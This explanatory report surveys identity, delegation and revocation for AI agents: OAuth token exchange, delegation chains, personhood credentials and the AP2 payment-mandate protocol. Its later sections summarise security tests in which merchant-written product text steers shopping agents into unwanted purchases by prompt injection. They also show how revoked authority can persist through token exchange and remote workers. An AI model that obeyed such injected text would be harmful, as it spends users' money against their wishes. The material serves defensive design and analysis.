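*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for identifying individual agents. It proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Instances of the same model can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The ID would contain a unique identifier and relevant information or links to it, much as an aircraft's tail number lets people look up its maintenance history.

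In one of their scenarios, an agent malfunctions and floods online forums with spam. Each forum can cancel the agent's access, but the agent can move on to another. With an ID, the forums could all report the same agent to its deployer, the company that runs it, and the deployer could shut it down.

In another scenario, a scammer's agent creates more agents at several companies to make fraudulent phone calls. If each agent's ID linked to the agent that created it, investigators could trace the calls to their source. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that police might be able to do this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so IDs would mainly save time. Scammers could also choose deployers that don't use IDs, unless phone companies refused to connect calls from agents without IDs.

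An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and signatures can prevent the first two attacks. Preventing the third requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent sends. These protections don't ensure that the information in an ID is accurate. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described its safety properties.

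Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that an agent's ID should link to the system's documentation, a record of incidents, and any agents that the system created or that created it. They think that adding the user's identity may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, as with critical infrastructure, and perhaps only for the authorities to see. Since most IDs would not identify the user, the deployer would usually be the first to answer for an agent.

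They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. That caution seems right, because there is little evidence yet about how well IDs work. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would be effective or practical at scale. Nine months later, Carleton still described shared credentials as the usual practice on platforms that host many agents.

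### What the US standards agency asked

In February 2026, NIST asked industry how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The two questions that directly concern human control are how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that the person can authorize its actions, and how to trace an action back to a human authorization in a way that nobody can later deny (non-repudiation).

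Booth and colleagues limited the initial project to agents inside organizations, where managers have more control over the systems involved. This left out external agents from untrusted sources, such as a stranger's agent visiting a small shop's website, but they said later work could cover public-facing agents and those that belong to individuals.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* used these comments to describe the problems. People commonly share their passwords with agents, as the FIDO Alliance had warned, and a business may be unable to tell the agent from its user. Employees also run agents under their own computer accounts, which makes it hard to prove later whether the person or the agent did something. The FIDO Alliance is exploring credentials that would belong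 to an agent but be bound to its user, though NIST described that work as in its early phases. It expects people to go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has also published a summary of the comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's newer term. The center now accepts feedback continuously and is still asking whether a demonstration project would be the best next step.

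NIST's guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) points out that it often influences purchasing requirements and regulators' expectations, especially in finance. If NIST advised companies to record which person authorized an agent's action, banks might start asking for that record before any law required it.

### Tracking and exclusion

Identifiers that help investigators trace harmful agents also help companies track people through their agents. Chan and colleagues compare this risk to that of browser cookies. Even if an ID doesn't name its user, websites could record where it appears and combine their records. If an agent works for someone for several months, those records could reveal what that person buys, reads and worries about. A deployer's database linking IDs to customer accounts would also attract thieves, and a government could demand access to it.

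Someone could also use an agent's ID to influence the agent's user. Advertisers might direct persuasive messages at the agent of a person about to buy a car, and political campaigns might do the same to voters' agents before an election. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

Services could exclude people without intending to. A service that treats certain patterns of activity as signs of fraud may turn away honest people whose agents behave in similar ways. People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID, so a service that required one could lock them out or force them to use a large company's agent. Chan and colleagues suggest free, automatically issued IDs for such agents, like the certificates Let's Encrypt issues to websites. This would remove the cost, but services could still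 reject IDs that weren't from companies they recognized.

### Revealing only what is needed

Proving one fact without revealing the others, as Lessig described, is called selective disclosure. In one common method, an issuer adds a different random number to each fact about the restaurant's owner, such as their name, address and authority to place orders. It then hashes each combination and signs the list of hashes. To show that the owner may order fish, the agent sends the supplier that one fact, its random number and the signed list. The supplier recomputes the hash and checks that it appears in the list. The random numbers stop the supplier from discovering the hidden facts by hashing likely guesses.

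This works well for a single exchange, but if the agent shows the same signed list to two suppliers, they can tell that they dealt with the same customer. Issuers can reduce this problem by giving the agent a batch of single-use credentials. More advanced cryptography can avoid it by letting the agent prove that a valid signature exists without revealing the signature.

Neither method stops a shop from asking for more information than it needs. A shop that needs only proof of authority can still insist on a name and address, and a customer with no alternative will probably provide them. Chan and colleagues also note that it is hard to stop a company that has a user's identity from passing it on.

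### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a narrower form of proof, which shows that its holder is a real person without showing which one. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a general design in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person's device then keeps a secret *s* and uses it to compute a different pseudonym *p* for each website *w*:

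p = F(s, w)

The function F always gives the same pseudonym *p* for the same person and site, so a site can limit each person to one account or ban someone who abuses it. Two sites can't match their pseudonyms, because they don't know the person's secret, *s*. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof showing that *p* comes from a secret the issuer certified, without revealing *s*.

An agent could use such a credential to show that it works for a real person. But the credential proves only that a person once obtained it. If the agent can use it freely, that person may know nothing about a particular purchase. People could also sell or rent out their credentials. The limit of one per person would make this harder to do on a large scale, though someone could still buy credentials from many people.

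The issuer's initial check can exclude people too. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identification, and the main alternatives can be intrusive. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, issues proof of personhood after scanning people's irises. Kenya suspended World's sign-ups in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting data there in 2024.

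The privacy that makes these credentials attractive also limits their use for accountability. If an agent cheats the fish supplier, the supplier can ban its pseudonym but can't find out whom to sue. A compromise could work like license plates, which anyone can read but only certain authorities can trace to an owner. The agent's operator would keep the principal's identity private and disclose it under a court order. That would still leave a database that thieves could steal and governments could misuse, so the compromise is easier to justify for large payments than for an agent comparing prices.

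## How authority passes from a person to an agent and is taken back

A supplier that knows whose agent it is dealing with still has to find out what that agent may do. Most agent systems use OAuth for this. The current core of the standard dates from 2012. In a proposed charter for the group that maintains it, the IETF (2026) describes OAuth as a way for users to give an outside application limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. For example, a printing website can fetch someone's private pictures from a photo-sharing site without gaining full control of the account.

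### One grant from request to expiry

Suppose a traveler wants a planning agent to make reservations through their account at a booking site. The agent sends the traveler's browser to the site's authorization server with a list of the permissions, or scopes, it is requesting. The traveler logs in there, so the agent never sees the password. A consent screen then shows the scopes, such as "view trips" and "make bookings". If the traveler approves, the server sends the browser back with a short-lived code. The agent proves its identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.

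The token typically lists the traveler, the agent, the service that should accept it, the scopes and the expiry time. The agent attaches it to each request, and the booking service refuses any request outside those limits. After the token expires, the agent needs a new one. If the server has also issued a refresh token, the agent can exchange that for new access tokens without the traveler seeing the consent screen again.

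The consent screen supports accountability, because the authorization server can withhold the token until the user approves. But OAuth also lets an agent get a token without a consent screen. In the client credentials grant, which Kasselman and colleagues list, an agent acting on its own behalf authenticates itself and receives a token directly.

### Acting for someone and impersonating them

The planning agent may delegate part of the work to a specialist hotel agent. It could forward its own token, but anyone who then stole that token could use everything it allows. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, defines an alternative. The hotel agent presents the token it received to an authorization server and gets a new one for the hotel's booking system.

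RFC 8693 permits two forms of the new token. In a delegation token, the "sub" field identifies the traveler and the "act" field identifies the hotel agent as the current actor. An impersonation token identifies only the traveler, so the hotel can't tell that an agent is involved. The request doesn't have to include the credential that identifies the acting agent, and without it the new token can only be an impersonation token.

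A token can also record the planning agent, in a second "act" field nested inside the first. But Jones and colleagues describe these earlier actors as "informational only", and a service MUST NOT use them to decide whether to grant access. A hotel that distrusts the planning agent can see that it was involved but is supposed to ignore this when it checks the token, so the record is much more useful for auditing a booking than for stopping one.

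RFC 8693 allows a server to issue a token with narrower permissions but doesn't require it to. *Bounded Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes recording a delegation chain from narrowing the authority passed along it. Many agents don't even have a recorded chain. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) found that agents often impersonate users by operating a browser, which gives the website no token to inspect.

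### Three linked credentials

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for a service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person gave it the necessary permissions. They use three credentials:

- The user's ID token comes from an identity provider, such as Google, and is the same kind that people already use to log in to other websites.
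- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- The delegation token authorizes that agent to act for that user, within stated limits and for a stated time.

The user signs the delegation token, which contains references, such as hashes, to the tokens that identify the user and the agent. If someone attaches the delegation token to a different agent, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. A service that trusts the identity provider can check the user, the agent and the grant together.

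Limits on an agent's authority are harder to get right than the signatures. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate an instruction such as "use the project files but not the financial ones" into rules that ordinary software can enforce, and that the user review those rules. They admit that users may miss errors in the translation, especially when the rules are long. They recommend restricting the resources an agent can reach, since software can reliably block a folder but can't easily judge whether an action belongs to a task. They leave standard scopes for common agent tasks to future research.

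In an example from South and colleagues, a project agent asks an accounting agent for data, and the accounting agent replies with its understanding of what it may read. Either the user or the project agent can approve that reply, so the user may have no part in the process after the first step. South and colleagues add that AI companies could act as identity providers without changing the user's experience. That would speed adoption, but if users don't notice that they are delegating authority, the delegation is poor evidence that they decided to.

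### The IETF's work in 2026

The proposed OAuth charter includes new mechanisms for agents that act for users across several organizations. Many candidates already exist. According to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher, a participant, told a meeting on 1 June that he had used Claude to find 32 drafts on agents from the previous six months, seven of them about how delegation works. He said this was more than he could process, and argued that agents need something more capable than one field for the user and one for the actor.

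At the same meeting, Pieter Kasselman distinguished quick fixes to existing OAuth systems from changes that could take nearly a decade because they require new infrastructure. If he is right, the quick fixes will be in use for years, so it matters whether they include a field identifying the person who gave approval.

The most advanced of the new specifications covers requests that cross from one organization to another. The agent exchanges its token at its own authorization server for a short-lived grant, then presents the grant to the other organization's server, which issues its own token. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, reports that the IETF's steering group approved this specification over the summer. The second organization learns who authorized the request, but it has to trust that the first server identified that person correctly.

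*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), an earlier-stage draft, gives people more control by letting a service that receives a risky request demand fresh approval for that one operation. DeCock gives the example of an agent that tries to wire $5,000 with a valid token. The bank refuses and returns a signed description of the transfer, which the agent can't alter without invalidating the signature. The agent's side passes the description to the authorization server, which finds the right person to approve the transfer and then issues a token for that transfer only.

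The other party can refuse to proceed without the approval, just as it can refuse a connection that lacks web encryption. A bank that bears fraud losses has a reason to demand approval, but a shop may have none. The draft also lets an organizational authority give the approval instead of a person, and DeCock says this authority could be a compliance workflow.

### A chain in which each grant can only narrow

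Suppose the traveler gives the planning agent a $500 budget for one trip. The planning agent gives a hotel agent $300 of it, and the hotel agent asks a booking agent to reserve one room for up to $240.

| Grant | Stated limits | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler to planning agent | $500, travel and hotels, one trip | Spend up to $500 on the trip |
| Planning agent to hotel agent | $300, hotels | Spend up to $300 on hotels for the trip |
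| Hotel agent to booking agent | $240, one room at a named hotel | Make that one booking |

*Vouchsafe* (2026) states the rule formally. The authority at the end of a chain is the intersection of all the grants along it, or whatever every grant allows. For money, this is the smallest limit:

min(500, 300, 240) = 240

If the hotel agent wrote $400 into the last grant, the booking agent would still have only min(500, 300, 400) = $300. *AgentCap* (2026) is stricter and treats a grant that would widen authority as malformed, so the booking agent would get nothing. Either way, no agent can pass on more than the traveler gave, however long the chain is.

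However, the rule doesn't limit total spending. The planning agent could also give a car-rental agent $300. Both grants are below $500, and every check on each chain would pass, but together the agents could spend $600. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) identifies this gap in the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), a proposal that carries a dollar limit along a chain of tokens. The limit applies to each token and is not a running balance, so other software has to add up the spending. To protect the $500, some system has to track every purchase, or the planning agent has to divide the budget into single-use grants that add up to no more than $500.

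### Confirming that a chain starts with a person

Before accepting the booking, the hotel's system can verify the chain. In *AgentCap*, the verifier starts at the last grant and works back to the first. At each step it checks that the signature is valid, the limits have not widened, and nobody has revoked the grant. It repeats these checks for every request. But a policy engine, which is software that applies an organization's rules, signs the first token in an *AgentCap* chain, so passing every check doesn't show that a person approved anything.

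The "sub" field doesn't show whether a chain begins with a person, because it may refer to the user who authorized access, a program acting alone or an AI agent acting for someone else (McGuinness, *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*). *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a standard way to record what kind of entity each actor is. If the first principal had such a label, the hotel could at least reject chains that begin with a program.

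To believe the label, the hotel would also need a signature from an issuer it trusts and evidence that the person logged in and approved these particular limits. OpenID Connect, the login standard that South and colleagues build on, already lets an identity provider record when and how a user logged in. A record of the approved limits is less common. *HDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for tracing authority back to a human, would keep a separate signed token for each authorization. If the planning agent later needed $700, a new token would refer to the old one, so an auditor could see when the budget grew. Two people can also approve jointly by signing linked tokens, as a company might require for large purchases.

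This establishes who could be asked about the request, but it doesn't prove that the traveler understood it. Most tokens now don't establish who could be asked. *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable delegation chain.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

Now suppose that the traveler changes their mind and revokes the grant. If the booking service checks each token's signature and expiry time by itself, it won't know about the revocation, and the token will work until it expires. An agent that acts once every *t* seconds with a token that lasts *L* seconds can take up to

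N = L / t

further actions. At one action every two seconds, a 60-minute token allows 3,600 / 2 = 1,800 and a 5-minute token allows 150. Those are the worst cases, in which the traveler revokes the grant just after the agent has received a new token. If the revocation comes at a random moment, the average is half as many.

Shorter lifetimes mean more work for the issuer. The last column of the table assumes a million agents working at the same time.

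| How the service checks | Most actions after revocation | Average | Requests to the issuer per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| By itself, 60-minute tokens | 1,800 | 900 | About 280 |
| By itself, 5-minute tokens | 150 | 75 | About 3,300 |
| By itself, 1-minute tokens | 30 | 15 | About 16,700 |
| Asks the issuer before every action | Close to none | Close to none | 500,000 |

Live checks also add a network delay to every action, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that checking all the parent tokens takes longer as the chain grows. The delay is probably tolerable for an agent that acts every two seconds. Depending on the issuer is a bigger problem, because every agent would stop if the issuer went offline. The issuer would also see each service the agent visits, and South and colleagues worry that identity providers could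 use such information to profile users.

A service could check tokens itself when an agent searches for hotels but ask the issuer before the agent pays. Lifetimes can also depend on how much an agent is trusted. In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026), one of two time limits is two hours for the most trusted agents and five minutes for the least trusted. An agent that acts once every two seconds could take 3,600 actions in two hours and 150 in five minutes.

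The issuer can also notify services when someone revokes a grant, so the services don't have to check constantly. Kasselman and colleagues say a service that receives such a notice MUST stop accepting the token without undue delay. But they say only that services MAY subscribe to the notices, so a service can avoid this duty by not subscribing.

### Authority that survives revocation

The arithmetic so far covers a single token, but an agent can also exchange one token for another. RFC 8693 creates no tight link between the two, and whether revoking the first also cancels the second depends on the system. *ResidualAuth* (2026) cites Vault, HashiCorp's software for managing credentials, as one of the systems that do link tokens. When Vault revokes a token, it normally also revokes any tokens created from it.

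Without such a link, the delay can add up. Suppose the traveler revokes the grant just after the planning agent gets a 60-minute token, and the authorization servers further along check only a token's signature and expiry. The hotel agent could exchange that token in its last minute for a new 60-minute one, and the booking agent could do the same an hour later. The agents could then keep using the traveler's authority for almost three hours after the revocation, long enough for about 5,400 actions if only one agent worked at a time. A server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the old one, but RFC 8693 doesn't require that.

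Even revoking every token may not stop work that another company has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has put a message in a queue and reserved something with a provider. Its controller cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the local program exit. A remote worker then takes the message from the queue and completes the transaction.

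Zhu and Wang propose that each provider install a barrier at the point where an action takes effect, to reject anything that depends on the canceled authority. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through when the controller only canceled the task, or withdrew the authority without the barriers. When the controller withdrew the authority with the barriers in place, the provider rejected the action. The tests were small and used no outside providers, but they show a weakness in any "stop" button that controls only the user's own agent. The protocol also reports "indeterminate" when a provider doesn't supply enough evidence, which is more accurate than telling the user that everything has stopped. It can't reverse a booking that went through before the barrier was in place.

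### Where a person's authority thins out

A valid delegation chain can start with a real person and still reflect very little of what that person decided, partly because scopes are often broad. Someone who lets an agent read documents and send email has probably not considered that it could email the documents to a stranger. *Bounded Agents* uses this pair of permissions to show that a token can list what an agent may do without ruling out dangerous combinations.

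Standing consent is a less visible problem. Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen or revoked token works, but an agent with a refresh token can keep replacing them. An agent that renews a 5-minute token around the clock for a year makes about 105,000 renewals, all of which may rest on one click of approval up to a year earlier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the general problem authorization decay. A token may still be valid after the task is finished or the user has changed the instructions, and an action that made sense at the first step may no longer make sense by the fiftieth.

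Asking for approval more often helps only partly, because too many requests lead people to choose options such as "remember my approval", which creates more standing consent. Tying approval to the task would probably work better. The traveler's approval could end when the trip is booked, or after a fixed number of purchases, and the agent would have to ask again only if it needed more.

Many grants have no individual behind them. A company's administrator can approve an application once for all employees, and an agent using the client credentials grant may have only the company's name behind it. The company may still be responsible for what the agent does. South and colleagues discuss a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. A customer who wants compensation may be better off suing a company than a junior employee.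 But the company's liability doesn't give anyone the job of catching a bad order before it goes through.

Companies also have a practical reason to avoid naming a person. In *xChk* (2026), a design for verifying agents' identities, revoking the person at the start of a chain also invalidates every agent below them. The company then has to verify that person again or find another one. If a purchasing manager resigned and the company revoked their authority, all the agents they had authorized would stop until somebody else took responsibility for them. This helps accountability, but a company that can't tolerate the interruption will prefer to grant authority in its own name.

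## How a signed mandate authorizes an agent to pay

An access token can show a booking site that an agent may make reservations. But a card payment also involves a bank, a card network and a payment processor, and one company's token is usually of little use to the others. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives all of them a signed mandate they can check. A mandate is open while it only sets limits on what an agent may buy or pay, and closed once it fixes one transaction.

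AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. This version defines two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account. It goes to the companies that handle the money, so the bank doesn't have to see what the agent is buying.

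### Who does what

AP2 divides the work among five roles.

| Role | Job | What it checks | Can a language model run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and drafts the mandates | Nothing that others rely on | Yes, AP2 expects this |
| Trusted surface | Shows the mandates to the user and collects consent | That the user has authenticated and agreed | No |
| Merchant | Signs the final checkout and fulfills the order | The checkout mandate | Yes, except for the checks |
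| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Releases a payment token | The payment mandate | Yes, except for the checks |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment | That the token fits this checkout | Yes, except for the checks |

One company can fill several of these roles, or all five. For example, the maker of a shopping agent could also supply the wallet and the approval screen. The checks are then less independent than they appear in the table, because the company that gains from a sale could also record the customer's consent.

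### Why a language model can't run the approval screen

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a product description, changes what the agent does. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own. If a language model ran the approval screen, the same hostile text could reach it too, and the user might approve a $199 purchase that the screen described as a $19 one. To prevent this, AP2 requires the approval screen, called the trusted surface, to be ordinary software that no language model controls.

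All verification of a mandate must happen in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. A merchant can use a language model to talk to customers' agents, but it can't use the model to check whether a mandate is valid. A persuasive message might cause a language model to accept $210 as within a $200 limit, but it wouldn't affect code that compares the two numbers.

These two rules are stricter than anything in MCP about human consent, but they are just as hard for an outsider to check. A merchant has to decide whether to trust that the holder of the signing key showed the screen properly.

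### A purchase with a person present

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a pair of sneakers and stays at their phone. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout listing the item and its price. The agent then drafts closed mandates for that purchase and passes them to the trusted surface. The user reads the details and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or another form of authentication. The trusted surface then creates the signed mandates.

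The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and releases a token for this purchase. The merchant receives the token with the checkout mandate, compares that mandate with the cart and asks its processor to take the payment. Both the merchant and the processor return signed receipts. During this process, any party, including the bank that issued the card, can require an extra check such as 3-D Secure, in which the cardholder confirms the payment with the bank.

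AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often replace this procedure, because the person approves the final cart anyway. The mandates matter more when nobody is there to approve the cart.

### The $199 shoe

If the user won't be present for the purchase, the agent must first state its interpretation of the user's request. The user then approves a set of limits instead of a finished cart, and leaves. AP2 gives the example of a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers in a women's size 9.

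| Seconds elapsed | Record | Signed with | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open checkout mandate | The agent provider's key | One pair of these sneakers, from one permitted merchant |
| 0 | Open payment mandate | The agent provider's key | Up to $200, to the same merchant |
| 13 | Closed payment mandate | The agent's key | $199 from a card ending in 4242 |
| 19 | Closed checkout mandate | The agent's key | The merchant's signed checkout for $199 |
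| 3,600 | None | None | Both open mandates expire |

Each open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandate couldn't use it without the matching private key. When the agent presents the open and closed payment mandates together, the credential provider checks that the right agent signed, that the $199 payment is within the $200 limit, and that the payee is on the list. The merchant separately checks that it is a permitted seller and that the cart holds one pair of the approved sneakers.

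Hashes link these records. Both closed mandates carry the hash of the merchant's signed checkout, and in the example both copies begin with "NivWhuqf". If the merchant raised the price after the agent had signed, the new checkout would have a different hash and neither mandate would match it. Each closed mandate also carries the hash of the open mandate it relies on, and the open payment mandate carries the hash of the open checkout mandate, so the agent can't use the $200 allowance for a different errand. Each receipt carries the hash of the closed mandate it was issued for.

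The merchant doesn't need to see the $200 limit, from which it could infer that the customer might pay another dollar. But AP2 lets a merchant act as its own payment processor, and processors check the payment mandates, so some merchants could probably learn the limit anyway.

### When the person has to come back

A merchant or credential provider returns an "unresolved constraint" error if it doesn't recognize one of the limits in a mandate or can't tell whether the purchase meets it. The agent can then bring the user back to approve the closed mandates directly. This means someone other than the agent's maker can trigger a check that helps keep the agent accountable. A merchant can also insist on confirmation if the request is too vague, for example if it doesn't name a specific product.

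In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2's defined limits can specify the price, the merchant, the quantity and a list of acceptable products, but not how close the seats are. Unless the seller has given the seats near the stage their own product codes, the agent has to judge what counts as close, or someone has to define a new type of limit.

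AP2 makes new limits fairly safe to add, because a party that doesn't recognize a limit must treat it as failing rather than ignore it. For example, a regulator or bank could define a limit requiring a person to approve any purchase over $500, and a merchant that didn't recognize it would have to refuse the purchase. However, the agent drafts the mandates, so somebody would still have to make sure it included the limit.

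Some failures do not bring the person back into the transaction. If the sneakers cost $201, the mandate would not cover the purchase, and AP2 treats that as a final rejection. The agent would need a new mandate, which requires a new approval.

### How far one approval can stretch

In the shoe example, the agent provider signs the limits with its key and the agent signs the purchase with its own, so neither signature comes from a key that belongs to the shopper. AP2 allows this because a merchant or credential provider can keep a list of agent providers it trusts to ask their users properly. AP2 also requires the agent provider to keep its signing key out of the agent's reach, but an outsider can't easily check that either. The provider's signature proves that the provider vouched for the user's consent, which is weaker evidence than a signature from the user.

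The alternative is a credential issued by someone other than the agent provider, such as a digital payment card in the user's phone. In AP2's example, a user buys a $150 rabbit. The phone displays the purchase, and the user's approval signs the checkout and payment mandates together. The phone receives the display text separately from the mandates, so its software has to make sure that they match. A merchant that trusts the card's issuer can accept the signature whichever agent the customer uses. This gives better evidence of consent than a provider's signature, but every user first needs such a credential. A provider can start signing as soon as merchants trust it, so early products may favor provider signatures despite the weaker evidence.

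One approval can also cover many payments. A mandate can let the agent pay daily, monthly or on demand, and a limit on the number of payments is optional. If the agent can pay up to $200 at a time, 12 times, one approval authorizes up to $2,400. Adding a total budget of $1,000 would stop a series of $199 payments after the fifth, because a sixth would bring the total to $1,194. A total budget addresses the gap in delegation chains where each grant is checked but the spending is never added up, as long as the party enforcing the budget sees every payment.

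| Rule in version 0.2 | Strength | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| No language model runs the trusted surface | MUST | No |
| Verification happens in deterministic code | MUST | No |
| An open mandate names the agent's key | MUST | Yes |
| An open mandate expires as soon as the task allows | RECOMMENDED | They see the date but may not know the task |
| The agent's software lets the user manage active mandates | SHOULD | Only the user sees it |
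| The credential provider, network or processor rejects overlapping purchases | MAY | They do the checking |

RECOMMENDED has the same force as SHOULD. An open mandate that allowed payments on demand, with no budget, no maximum number of payments and no expiry date, would apparently still conform to AP2. A careful bank could refuse it, but the protocol doesn't require it to.

After the sneaker purchase, the open mandates stay valid for another 3,581 seconds. AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second, overlapping purchase unless it has received a rejection of the first. But the security section makes the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent responsible for following this rule, even though AP2 treats that portion as a potential attacker. This may be a drafting mistake, because another section suggests having deterministic code check each purchase before the agent's key signs it. The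 companies that could independently stop a second payment are allowed but not required to do so.

AP2 doesn't cover one agent passing a mandate to another. The sneaker agent couldn't properly pass its $200 allowance to a specialist agent, because the mandate names only the first agent's key. A developer could get around this by letting both agents use that key, but then the records wouldn't show that a second agent was involved.

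### What changed since version 0.1

The version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025 had three mandates. An intent mandate set the conditions for a purchase made in the user's absence, a cart mandate recorded the user's approval of an exact cart, and a payment mandate showed the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. Version 0.2 uses the same checkout and payment mandates whether or not the user is present, and leaves them open when the user approves only limits.

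Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presented payments without a person present as a main addition in version 0.2, and gave the example of buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. The earlier version already included plans for such purchases, but version 0.2 specifies how the agent signs them and how others check the limits.

In the original overview, the user signed the cart mandate. Version 0.2 also accepts an agent provider's signature, so the evidence of human approval can be weaker even though the protocol is more precise.

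The current payment mandate has no separate field for whether the user was present, but a company can infer this from who signed the purchase. If the agent signed it under an open mandate, the user approved only the limits. Counting these payments would give researchers roughly the measure of unsupervised AI spending that Kulveit and colleagues wanted, although some payments counted as supervised would come from people who had barely looked at the screen.

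### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026. It links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase in one record, according to Mastercard's chief digital officer in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026). The record is a chain of signed credentials. It uses selective disclosure so that no single participant sees all of it, according to the FIDO Alliance. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* labels the specification a draft, version 0.1.

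Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. But the two overlap, since AP2's mandates are already signed and its designers intend them as evidence. Verifiable Intent also works with other payment protocols, and it ties the user's identity to a cryptographic key, often through authentication on the user's own device. This could fill the gap left by agent providers' signatures, because a bank would have evidence linked to the cardholder as well as the agent provider's word. Kaushik worries that protocols will represent consent differently unless one body coordinates them. The FIDO Alliance now has both specifications, so it is well placed to combine them.

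Fourez expects merchants to use the record to judge whether a purchase made without a person present needs further confirmation. A merchant risks losing the sale by asking, but it may also have to refund a disputed card payment, so it has some reason to ask when an order looks strange.

### Security tests and proposed defenses

Several teams have tested AP2 and agree that its main weakness arises before anyone signs. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which examined version 0.1, found that mandates give strong guarantees about what an agent executes but do not constrain how it decides. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found the same problem in version 0.2. Merchants write the product descriptions that agents read, and in the tests such text could steer an agent toward a purchase the user hadn't wanted while every signature remained valid. AI models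 varied widely in how well they resisted, and more expensive or more capable models were not reliably safer. Google accepted one of the reported problems as a moderate-severity bug.

AP2's designers rely on the limits in open mandates to contain this kind of damage. Tight limits do contain it, but Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases with a person present left them empty. Empty limits matter less in that case because the person approves the actual cart. Still, someone who sees only the cart may not learn that a cheaper product would have met their needs.

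Louck and colleagues propose comparing the signed cart with the listing the agent originally displayed, and rejecting any new item, changed price or different payee. This needs only simple arithmetic and identity checks, so it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, but it can't detect a bad choice between two genuine products. To address that, they would ask the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a more expensive product and the user hasn't set a budget. In a test with 24 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product, this rule interrupted all 16 users who had set no budget and none of the 8 who had. Setting a budget therefore avoids the interruption, but it also lets the agent choose a more expensive product within that budget without asking.

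Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, cataloged 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk. They found no complete public deployment and built their own, so their results indicate what could go wrong but not how often it will. Several of their defenses would require the trusted surface to display the exact maximum payment, warn the user if the mandate doesn't restrict who can receive the money, and sign only what it displayed. They would also let a merchant's text report a price or fee but never justify raising the user's limit. These additions are sensible, and the FIDO Alliance could write most of them into the specification while AP2 is still under review.

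### Mandates as evidence in a dispute

If a customer disputes a payment, an investigator can recompute the hash of the merchant's checkout, repeat the original checks and match each receipt to its mandate. A valid mandate shows that a trusted key approved certain limits and that the purchase stayed within them. It has no field for the wording or layout of the screen, and it can't show whether the user understood the limits or whether the purchase was wise. AP2 therefore overstates the evidence, at least about the user, when it says that mandates checked this way can show what the user and the other parties saw.

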